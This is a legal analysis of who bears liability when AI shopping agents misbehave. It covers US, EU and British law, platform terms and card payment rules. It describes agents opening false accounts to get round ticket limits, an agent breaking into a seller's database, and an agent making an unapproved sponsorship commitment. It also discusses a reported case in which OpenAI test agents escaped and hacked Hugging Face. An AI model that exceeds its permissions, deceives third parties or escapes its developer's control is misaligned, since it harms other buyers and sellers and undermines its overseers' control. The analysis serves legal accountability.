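The family and the brokers differ mainly in what they knew. The brokers allegedly assembled thousands of identities and had read about the Act. The user never saw the limit or the false name, so the FTC would struggle to prove the actual or implied knowledge it needs for a penalty. It could still ask a court to order her not to do it again, though that would probably not be worth the agency's time. Her knowledge would be much easier to prove if she had told her agent to get round the limit, or had seen the second account appear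 and pressed "confirm". Even if she said she had never heard of the BOTS Act, a court could infer from objective circumstances, such as a posted limit and an invented name, that she knew she was doing something wrong.

The possible penalty is also far out of proportion to a family's purchase, since one violation can bring $53,088 and the two extra tickets cost $300. A court setting the amount has to consider the defendant's culpability, any earlier violations and her ability to pay, so she would owe far less than the maximum, if anything. In the cases described here, the FTC sued companies in the ticket trade and, in *Key Investment Group*, three individuals who allegedly bought and resold tickets with them. The agency has shown no interest in pursuing people who wanted seats for themselves.

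In variant B, the user resells two of the six tickets, so the ban on sales also applies, and it matters which two she sells. If the agent bought four tickets through her own account without circumventing any controls, she may lawfully resell any of those four, but not the two from the false account. If the agent also had to defeat the bot test to buy the first four, the ban may cover all six.

Suppose she sells the two tickets from the false account. If they carry a stranger's name, she should probably have known that something was wrong, which is enough to make her liable. If nothing on them looks odd, the government would have to show that she took part in the circumvention or could control it. The argument against Ticketmaster would then apply to her as well. She could have watched the agent, required approval for each step or cancelled the order, so on a broad view she could control what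 it did even though she never knew about it. A court should hesitate to accept this, because the ability to control conduct means little without some way of noticing it. Ticketmaster allegedly had reports that named the worst offenders, whereas the user could have stopped the false account only if something had told her to look.

She violates the American Act even if she sells the tickets to a friend at cost, provided the conditions on knowledge or control are met. In Britain, she commits an offense only if she already planned to profit when the agent bought the tickets, so deciding to sell after two relatives drop out does not make the purchase an offense.

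The developer resembles a broker in scale. At the illustrative ceiling of one circumvention in every 200 errands, 2.6 million ticket errands would produce 13,000 false accounts, as many as Key Investment Group allegedly had. The tickets would go to thousands of households that mostly wanted to use them, which is less offensive than hoarding them for resale. But a fan refused a seat because of the limit has lost it either way, and Congress described the Act's purpose as ensuring "equitable consumer access to tickets".

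If the developer counts as the person who circumvents, each of those accounts could be a separate violation. The developer's best defense would then be that penalties require knowledge, and every complaint from a ticket seller would weaken it. If only users count, the company whose software opened the accounts would not have committed a violation, and 13,000 people would each have committed one too small to pursue.

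The FTC does not appear to have said which view it takes. Its guidance on the Act addresses ticket sellers and resellers and doesn't mention AI agents. Mufarrige's speech covered both BOTS Act enforcement and AI without connecting them. Britain's competition regulator has said somewhat more about agents in general, but its warnings concern agents that businesses use to deal with customers, not those that customers use themselves.

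## Negligence and product liability

The ticket seller and the other buyers have little recourse under the statutes on hacking and scalping, because the CFAA requires intentional access and the BOTS Act gives them no express right to sue. In negligence and product liability, a claimant doesn't need to prove intent and can win by proving that the developer was careless or sold a defective product. But both bodies of law developed around injuries to people and damage to property, and an agent that misbehaves on a website usually causes only financial loss.

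### Proving that the developer was careless

In negligence, a claimant has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a foreseeable loss. The duty depends largely on the kind of loss, and is the hardest element for most people harmed by a shopping agent to prove.

A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula that requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an agent bypasses a restriction on one errand in 200, the illustrative ceiling used earlier, and each time costs other people $100. The expected loss is 50 cents an errand. The formula would require a check that prevented all of this loss if it cost 5 cents an errand, but not if it cost $2. Courts rarely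 do this calculation, but they weigh the same factors.

A claimant could also point to other developers' practices. OpenAI and Anthropic have their agents ask before making a purchase, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that the coding tools Claude Code and Codex can require approval before running commands or using the network. A developer whose agent has no approval step would have to explain its absence.

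The claimant doesn't need to know why the model acted as it did. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. The claimant also doesn't have to show that the developer could have predicted the exact sequence of events. After the incidents of summer 2026, a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable that agents get round restrictions, even if no one could have foreseen that this agent would find this flaw on this seller's site.

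Causation is harder to prove. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the careless part of the developer's conduct must have caused the harm. If the developer's fault was leaving out an approval step for new accounts, the seller has to show that the user would have refused approval, but a user who wrote "whatever it takes" might have given it. If the fault was too little testing, the claimant has to show that more tests would have exposed the behavior and led the developer to fix it.

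Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks this problem justifies strict liability for AI developers. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain accident, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. On that reasoning, a developer that removed its safeguards against hacking would struggle to argue that its agent might have hacked the seller anyway.

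### A safer design

American product liability law recognizes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. An agent that invents a customer is more likely to have a design defect, because the developer supplied the same model to everyone.

Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed. A Missouri appeals court held that year that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California treated some design features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims. None of these cases involved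 an agent acting on someone else's website, so a claimant would be wise to plead negligence as well.

Under the *Restatement*'s test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant therefore has to describe a safer agent. For the false account, that might be an agent that asks before opening any account, or one that enters only names the user has supplied. Either change would be fairly cheap to build, though the developer could reply that constant requests for approval defeat the purpose of an agent. Yao also warns that users may get used to confirmation screens and stop reading them.

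For variant A, the hacking classifiers on Anthropic's released models are an existing example of a safer design. A developer whose shopping agent had no comparable safeguard would need a good reason for leaving it out, such as evidence that a classifier like this blocked too many legitimate purchases.

California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove the design's benefits outweigh its risks. She can also win by showing the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and few consumers expect a shopping assistant to read strangers' data.

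A failure-to-warn claim would help the user most. She could argue that she would have supervised the agent if the developer had warned her it might open false accounts. Courts often presume that people would have followed a warning, which makes causation easier to prove. But a warning to the user does not protect a seller who never sees it, and under the *Restatement* it does not excuse a developer for leaving out a reasonable safety feature.

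Many states also let a jury infer a defect from an obvious malfunction. Ramakrishnan would extend this idea to negligence by letting a jury find the developer careless, without expert evidence, when a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human. He points out that victims may struggle to find independent experts, since many have worked for the big AI companies or depend on them for access. Variant A would probably support that inference, and using the false name might, but buying two tickets too many would not.

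Product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes commercially. A subscription shopping agent probably meets that condition, but a model that escapes from a developer's internal tests does not. Negligence is therefore the main private claim for a company in Hugging Face's position.

### When the only loss is money

Courts generally do not award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the company that had hired the boat lost the use of it. The Supreme Court denied the company compensation because the propeller belonged to someone else. Product liability is similarly limited to harm to people and to property other than the product itself.

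One reason for the rule is that a single accident can cause financial losses to many people. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local shops lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the shops could not recover their lost income in negligence, partly because it saw no workable way to limit who could recover. Another reason for the rule is that businesses can often protect themselves by contract.

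Ramakrishnan shows how badly the rule fits AI agents by imagining a stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market. The trader is not liable to someone who loses money by following the parrot's advice. The usual doctrine treats a developer whose carelessly tested agent defrauds people the same way, even though the developer built the agent that deceived them.

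The ticket seller's losses are all of this kind. It was paid for the two extra seats, so it has mainly lost staff time and perhaps the goodwill of an artist who wanted fans treated fairly. A court would expect it to rely on its contract with the user, and it has no contract with the developer. California sometimes makes an exception when a transaction was meant to affect the claimant, as in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), where a restaurant closed because of delays by a contractor its landlord had hired. But the developer's deal with its customer was not meant to benefit ticket sellers.

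Variant A adds the cost of investigating the break-in, but that cost may not be recoverable. Ramakrishnan describes a model that keeps entering a company's database without damaging anything, forcing the company to spend heavily on assessing the threat. He concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy and suggests that courts create a duty based on the CFAA. The CFAA's bar on claims for negligent software design does not apply to state tort law, but a judge might still hesitate to create a claim that Congress had rejected.

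The seller's best precedent may be *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had cheated them, even though they had lost only money. It did so because they alleged that the bank should have known he was a risk. A seller that had repeatedly complained to a developer about false accounts could make a similar argument, but it would be asking the court to take the considerable step of treating software like a dishonest employee.

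The fan who missed a ticket is even less likely to succeed. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant's act more likely than not caused his loss. If 500 people were trying to buy the last two seats, each had about a 0.4% chance of getting one, so no fan can prove that he lost a seat, even though the group certainly lost two. He also has no contract with the developer, and his loss is a night out or the extra cost of a resale ticket.

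The buyers in variant A have suffered a more serious wrong, but their claim depends on what happened to the data. In federal court, they need a concrete injury, and a risk of later misuse is often not enough for damages. If a thief empties a buyer's bank account, the loss is clear, but it is still financial. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a claim for financial loss in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), after hackers stole employees' records from a medical center and filed false tax returns. The duty in that case fell on the employer, which had collected the records. Extending it to the developer of an intruding agent seems reasonable, since the developer is closer to the wrong, but *Dittman* did not decide that.

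### California v. OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive has said he doesn't plan to sue over the July break-in, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A state can bring a case even if it lost nothing itself, and California did so on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office relies on two statutes. One is the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other concerns public nuisances, which are unreasonable interferences with rights the whole public shares, such as the right to clean water. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended anyone to be hacked.

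California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight;
- deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
- broke its own internal policies while assuring customers and the public that its testing was secure; and
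- gave investigators little beyond published material and redacted messages.

The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants the court to make OpenAI end the alleged nuisance, change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

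But if every lab has the problem, it becomes harder for any of them to say they couldn't have foreseen it.

The nuisance claim is uncertain because courts disagree about whether nuisance law covers companies' products and business decisions. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply the state's nuisance law to a maker of opioid painkillers. The deception claim is more conventional and may depend on what OpenAI had promised about its testing.

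The case concerns experiments, and the complaint acknowledges that OpenAI adds safeguards to the models it releases, so a victory would not establish that a consumer agent is defective. The case could still produce evidence about what developers knew, which private claimants could use. Any civil penalties would go to public funds, not to people an agent had harmed.

### The barred defense of autonomy

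AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, prevents developers and users facing any of these civil claims in California from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it may change less than it seems to. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used the defense successfully, and cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an attempt to use it. The statute also creates no new claim, so the ticket seller would still have to prove a duty, a breach and a loss that the law compensates.

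Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would bar any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to preserve other defenses, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

The developer in variant A cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but can argue that it tested the agent thoroughly and that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do this. A jury may not see much difference between the two defenses, but the second focuses on what the developer did beforehand, and it fails if the logs contain earlier break-ins.

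### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and a substantial update to an older agent may count as a new product. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside commercial activity.

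The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The Directive makes this easier. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that a claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

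A European buyer would thus have a much easier time obtaining an agent's logs and proving that it malfunctioned. But few of the people in the ticket example could use these advantages, because of the limits on who can claim and for what:

| Claimant | Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket seller | Staff time, investigation costs | No, because only natural persons can claim |
| Fan who missed a ticket | A seat, or the cost of a resale ticket | No, because the loss is purely financial |
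| Buyers in variant A | Privacy | No, unless they suffer a covered injury, such as medically recognized psychological harm |
| User whose agent deletes her family photos | Destroyed personal data | Yes |

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. National law may still provide compensation for other losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault claims involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

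The buyers have a better claim under the EU's data protection law, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse after a data breach can be enough. The natural defendant is the seller that held their data.

The new Directive will not apply in Britain, though it will in Northern Ireland if the required steps are taken there. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software supplied without a physical object. English negligence law generally excludes claims for purely financial loss, so a British ticket seller would face the same obstacle as an American one.

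### Yao's test: tools, joint plans and drift

Even if a court accepts that a loss is recoverable, it has to decide whether the user or the developer bears it. Yao proposes to decide this by using the agent's log to check how the harmful step relates to the user's plan.

When the user controls every step, the software is a tool, and ordinary product liability applies. When the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, the two are planning jointly. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, so the user answers for the means only if she controlled or knowingly approved them. Otherwise, the developer or the company that deployed the agent may be liable. When the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, it has drifted. Yao compares this to an employee's frolic, and would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

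Yao gives the real example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao classes this as joint planning because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. On this view, Heyneman should not answer for a five-figure commitment he never approved, unless he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make payments.

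A court would classify a step by checking whether the log contains a human goal, whether a chain of subgoals connects that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission to take the step, and whether the step crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. Steps that affect third parties or have legal consequences are high-risk.

The false ticket account counts as joint planning under this test. It served the user's goal but also deceived a third party, so the agent should have asked first. This is a sensible result for an ordinary consumer.

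In Variant A, if the agent exploited the flaw to get the tickets, the break-in also served the user's goal, so it was not drift. The developer would then be strictly liable for an agent that strayed from its task and wrote something rude, but perhaps not for one that broke into a database to complete its task. The seriousness of the act matters only to whether the agent needed confirmation, but for the victims it should matter more than whether the agent was still trying to buy tickets.

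The comparison with an employee's frolic is also strained. An employer escapes liability for a frolic partly because the employee acted for himself and can be sued. An AI agent does not act for itself and cannot be sued, so the doctrine explains why the user should escape liability but not why the developer should pay. Yao relies on product liability to reach the developer, which again raises the questions of whether software is a product and whether product liability covers financial loss. Strict liability for a design defect is also often less strict than its name suggests, because the usual test is whether a safer design was reasonable.

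The test works better as a guide to evidence and reasonable care. Yao's proposed standard would require developers to seek confirmation before high-risk steps, disclose uncertainty, check periodically that the agent is still following the user's goals, and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. If the logs were missing or selective, a court could draw conclusions against the developer. Yao acknowledges that no one has tested the framework against actual case outcomes.

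### Sharing the loss

More than one party may be at fault, and most American states let a jury divide responsibility by percentages. Lior thinks the big AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share. A firm that switched off a model's confirmation steps to make its shopping agent faster would be an obvious candidate for a share.

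The user's share of liability depends on what she knew and chose. Yao would increase that share if the user turned on a fully autonomous mode after a clear warning, but would not treat that choice as permission for every legally significant act. For example, a user who lets her agent send messages unsupervised has not agreed to let it defame people.

The seller in variant A may also be at fault for leaving a flaw in its site. If it sues the developer and a jury finds the seller 40% responsible, it recovers at most 60% of its compensable loss. In some states, it would recover nothing if it bore more than half of the blame. The seller's share of the blame should be small if nobody knew about the flaw, but could be large if the seller had ignored it for months. The developer can't rely on the flaw as a complete excuse.

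The buyers did nothing wrong, so the seller's carelessness doesn't reduce their compensation. Suppose one buyer proves a recoverable financial loss of $1,000, and a California jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the seller and 10% on the user. The buyer can generally collect the full $1,000 from any of the three, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. For emotional distress, each pays only its own share. In practice the buyer would pursue the companies first, but if they were insolvent, the user could have to pay the full $1,000.

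The buyers may find it easiest to sue the seller. California's privacy statute lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving financial loss, when a business's poor security exposes certain unencrypted data, such as a card number with its security code. Someone must have taken or disclosed the data, not just had access to it. An agent that sent the page to its developer's servers may have done that. If 10,000 buyers were affected, the seller could owe at least $1 million for a break-in by someone else's software, and it is unclear how much it could recover from the developer.

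## Terms of service, indemnities and payment rules

A court may order a developer to pay for what its agent did, and the developer's contract with the user may then let it recover the money from them. The platform's contract with the user can shift a loss in the same way, as can the model maker's contract with a company that builds a product on its model. A contract generally binds only the parties to it. The other ticket buyers in variant A have no contract with the developer, so the limits in its terms don't affect their claims.

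### What platforms require of agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require an agent to identify itself in every request by adding "Agent/" and its name to the user-agent string. It may not imitate human typing or complete a CAPTCHA, and it must answer truthfully when asked whether it is human and stay away once Amazon tells it to. The customer accepts responsibility for everything that happens under her account, and Amazon may cancel orders or close the account at its sole discretion. A customer whose agent hides its identity may therefore be breaking her contract with Amazon, although she can't change what the software sends.

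Amazon kept these rules when it revised its conditions in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026).

Target allows AI agents but makes the customer pay for their mistakes. EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* explains that a customer must explicitly allow an outside agent, such as Google's Gemini, to sign in to her account or place orders. Target then treats the agent's purchases as authorized by her, including orders for the wrong items, as TechSpot points out. According to a clause recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, she must also review what the agent does and promptly report anything she believes is unauthorized.

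Ticket sellers can act against the false account without any rule on AI. Front Gate Tickets' *Terms of Sale* forbid using multiple accounts or false information to get around a ticket limit. If a buyer tries this, the company may cancel any of her orders, close her account and ban her from buying again. It may refund the face value of the tickets but not the fees. Ticketmaster's terms, which ConductAtlas also records, let the company refuse purchases from any account it believes is associated with the buyer.

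In the ticket example, a seller with terms like these could cancel all six tickets, including the four the user was entitled to buy, without suing anyone.

### When the agent clicks "agree"

A platform can enforce its terms against a user only if she accepted them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, and that the visitor must do something that unambiguously shows agreement. The website in that case printed its notice in tiny gray type, so its visitors were not bound.

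An AI agent complicates both requirements. A model that works from a page's text reads tiny gray type as easily as a headline, but the user may see neither. If a court treats the software like a human agent, it could attribute the software's knowledge of the terms to the user. If the software is only a tool, there is no knowledge to attribute, and the seller would have to argue that the user accepted the risk of unread terms by using it to shop.

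The platform's position is much stronger if the user opened the account herself, because she accepted the general terms then and the platform doesn't have to rely on the agent's click. It is less certain that later changes bind her. PPC Land reports that Amazon emailed customers about its August revision and treats continued use of its services as agreement. If only the agent has used the account since the revision, a customer could argue that she never agreed to the changes.

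In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned advise developers to have agents pause and show the user the terms before accepting them, or at least keep a log and show it to the user afterwards. They point out that if the agent can't bind the user, the platform may block the agent or take action against the developer. The developer therefore has its own reason to ensure the user is bound.

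### Suing a developer that never agreed

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows that a contract claim can succeed where the CFAA offers little help. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit said the CFAA probably didn't forbid hiQ from collecting public profiles. That November, the trial court held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through the same scraping and through fake accounts its contractors opened, but left some of hiQ's defenses for trial. In December hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

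The settlement rested on more than contract law, because hiQ also accepted liability under the CFAA for using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages, which resembles what the ticket agent did. The parties negotiated the $500,000, so it is weak evidence of what a court would award for a few extra tickets.

More importantly, hiQ had itself accepted LinkedIn's agreement, while the developer of a shopping agent may never have opened an account with the ticket seller. Amazon's section on agents is written to cover anyone who enables an agent to use its services, but Amazon can't bind a company just by describing it in a contract with someone else.

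A court may still find that the developer accepted the terms by using the site after learning of them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court held Verio to terms that appeared each time its software queried Register.com's database, because Verio knew the terms and kept sending queries. Amazon made clear to Perplexity in an October 2025 letter that its disguised agents were unwelcome. But Verio itself had taken the data, whereas the Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity's customers, not Perplexity, entered Amazon's store. The *Verio* argument would be stronger against an agent that runs on its developer's servers.

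The platform could instead accuse the developer of interfering with the platform's contract with its customer. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a company sold a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, although the players' contracts forbade such programs. The trial judge held the company liable for interference, but the Ninth Circuit sent that claim back for trial because the parties disputed facts bearing on whether the interference was improper. A ticket seller would have to show that the developer knew about its contracts with customers and intentionally disrupted them, so a written complaint about false accounts would help its case considerably.

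The Ninth Circuit noted in its Perplexity ruling that Amazon can regulate access through its terms with customers. Amazon would then have to enforce those terms against its own shoppers, perhaps by closing their accounts. Since Amazon revised those terms in August, most claims against those customers would go to private arbitration. PPC Land points out that an award in one customer's case would set no precedent for the next.

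### What the user agrees to with the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic both make the user responsible for what their agents do. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, this responsibility covers the agent's actions, the content it shares and the transactions it makes for her. She must set clear instructions and suitable limits, review the agent's actions, monitor her accounts and promptly report payment errors. Those duties are hard to meet when a cloud browser keeps working after she closes her laptop.

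The liability caps and duties to indemnify appear in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually including legal fees. The information on Perplexity comes from machine-written summaries in two ConductAtlas records, *Perplexity AI Terms of Service* and a separate record of the indemnity clause.

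| Developer | Who bears claims over the agent's acts | Cap on what the developer owes the user | Uses it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user is responsible, but only businesses must indemnify OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Illegal, harmful or abusive activity, or violating anyone's rights |
| Anthropic | The user is responsible for "all Actions" and must indemnify Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Unauthorized access to any system, or deceiving any person |
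| Perplexity | The user must indemnify Perplexity for claims connected to specified conduct | Six months' payments or $100 | Anything except personal, non-commercial use |

Suppose the user pays $20 a month for her agent, and the seller cancels the two extra tickets and keeps her $300. She could recover at most $240 from the developer under OpenAI's cap and $120 under Anthropic's. She might get nothing under Anthropic's terms, because they exclude liability for direct as well as indirect losses, as far as the law allows.

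The indemnity has no such cap. If 10,000 buyers in variant A each won $100 from a developer with Anthropic's terms, the developer could in theory claim $1 million plus its legal fees from the user. No developer would expect to collect that from a consumer, and a court might well refuse to enforce the clause. But threatening to use it could still discourage the user from pressing her own claim.

Anthropic's ban on deception creates a similar problem. The ban makes sense when a user tells the agent to lie. But because users are also responsible for "all Actions", a user might be in breach if the agent invented a customer without telling her.

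### The model maker and the product maker

A company that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model may get little protection from its supplier. OpenAI promises to cover business customers that use its models through an API against claims that the output infringes intellectual property. That promise would not cover a ticket seller's complaint about false accounts. It also does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant safety features.

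Experimental products have even less protection. OpenAI excludes them from all its indemnities, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* do not oblige it to indemnify customers for beta services. A small firm building on a preview model may therefore have to pay the seller's whole claim itself, even if the fault lay in the model's training. It could still sue the model maker, subject to any liability limits in their contract. A large retailer has a better chance of negotiating broader protection.

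The model maker may also be protected against claims by the end user, with whom it has no contract. OpenAI's terms extend the liability limits its users accept to its suppliers, and Anthropic's do much the same. If a product maker copied this clause, its liability cap would also protect the company that supplied its model.

### Limits on one-sided terms

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which usually means one that the customer had no real choice about and that is unreasonably harsh. California law also voids terms that excuse a company from liability for its own fraud, willful injury or violations of law. Many states require especially clear wording before they enforce a promise to indemnify a party for its own negligence. These rules make it doubtful that Anthropic could enforce its indemnity in variant A if Anthropic itself were at fault. They give customers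 less help against a $100 cap on liability for an ordinary mistake.

Arbitration clauses face similar limits. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's clause, partly because its procedure for handling similar claims in bulk was unfair to customers. Amazon and OpenAI have since adopted or kept procedures that group similar claims once 25 customers bring them through the same or coordinated lawyers. Courts would have to examine those procedures separately. Both companies let customers use small claims court, the most realistic place to recover $300.

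Britain protects consumers more directly. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company can't exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and it can't limit its liability for breaching that duty to less than the price the customer paid. Any other term is not binding on the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The European Union has a similar fairness test. OpenAI has separate terms for users in Britain and the European Economic Area. The terms from Anthropic's Irish company still make the user responsible for "all Actions", but a European court could decline to apply that clause to an act the user didn't request and couldn't have prevented.

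Regulators can also challenge such terms, which matters because few customers will litigate over a small loss. PPC Land reports that Australia's competition regulator sued Amazon in June 2026 over five allegedly unfair terms connected with advertising on Prime Video.

### Paying by credit card

A user who didn't want a purchase may dispute the charge with her card company before suing anyone. Under the Truth in Lending Act, someone else's use of a credit card is unauthorized only if that person had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If the use was unauthorized, she owes at most $50. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the authority test is broad enough that it arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

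In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a credit card to buy fuel for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The appeals court held that the company had given him apparent authority by voluntarily giving him the card, so the $50 limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use didn't apply.

In the ticket example, the user asked for six tickets at $150, so she authorized a $900 charge. The false name doesn't make the payment unauthorized, because permission to spend the money is separate from permission to invent a customer. She would also benefit from the charge if she kept the tickets. A private limit of $120 a ticket probably wouldn't make the charge unauthorized, just as it probably wouldn't release her from the contract.

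She has better rights if something goes wrong with the tickets. A cardholder may dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, normally in writing within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. If the seller cancels the two extra tickets and keeps the $300, she can dispute the charge on this basis. The seller would reply that its terms allowed the cancellation, but a right to cancel doesn't clearly entitle it to keep both the money and the seats.

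### Paying by debit card

The debit rules, in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, protect the user less. Goodwin explains that if she gave someone the means to reach her account, such as a card number or password, the payment counts as authorized even when the agent exceeds what she intended. Notifying her bank changes this only for later payments.

She would therefore bear the full $900 on a debit card, even if she had asked the agent only to compare prices. Under the credit card rules, she could at least argue that the agent lacked apparent authority and refuse the tickets.

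| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the six tickets she requested, two under a false name | Authorized | Authorized |
| It paid $150 a ticket despite a private limit of $120 | Probably authorized | Authorized |
| It bought six tickets when she asked only for prices, and she refuses them | Depends on apparent authority, and she can dispute tickets she didn't accept | Authorized if she gave the agent her payment details |
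| The seller canceled two tickets and kept $300 | She can dispute the charge | No equivalent federal right, though her bank may help under card-network rules |

*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes liability limits that apply only to unauthorized transfers. A customer whose stolen debit card is used by a thief owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and up to $500 if she waits longer. If she leaves a statement unchallenged for 60 days, she may lose everything taken after that.

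Saved cards are harder to classify. A user who let the agent into a shop account with a debit card on file could argue that she never gave it the card, but the bank would answer that she knew the account could spend her money. ConductAtlas records that Target lets customers withdraw an agent's permission in their account settings, but this may not solve the problem, because the debit rule depends on notice to the bank.

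Both laws also refer to use or transfers by another "person", but software is not a person. A court could treat the agent as the user's tool and the payment as her own. It could instead treat the developer as the other person, but the developer would usually have the card details because the user supplied them. Either approach would leave her with the loss. As of November 2026, the payment-dispute company Chargeflow (2026) had found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulations under both laws.

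Under British law, a bank must normally refund a payment if the payer didn't consent to it in the way she had agreed with the bank. For credit card purchases, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes the card company liable alongside the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation, if the item was priced above £100 and up to £30,000. This could help a user whose ticket the seller wrongly canceled, but not one who no longer wants a ticket that the agent properly bought.

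### Recording what the user asked for

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the card company knew what the user had told her agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to buy two concert tickets at up to $400 each. It warns that without an accepted way to prove authorization, shops will probably use existing fraud controls that block agents.

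Card networks have begun to build ways to prove what a user authorized an agent to buy. Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce* mentions payment tokens that Mastercard and Visa have designed for AI agents. A token replaces the card number, and the network can tie it to a particular agent. Visa's Intelligent Commerce also lets the user set spending limits and conditions. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, introduced with Google in March 2026, links the user's identity, the user's instructions and the resulting purchase in a record that is hard to alter without detection.

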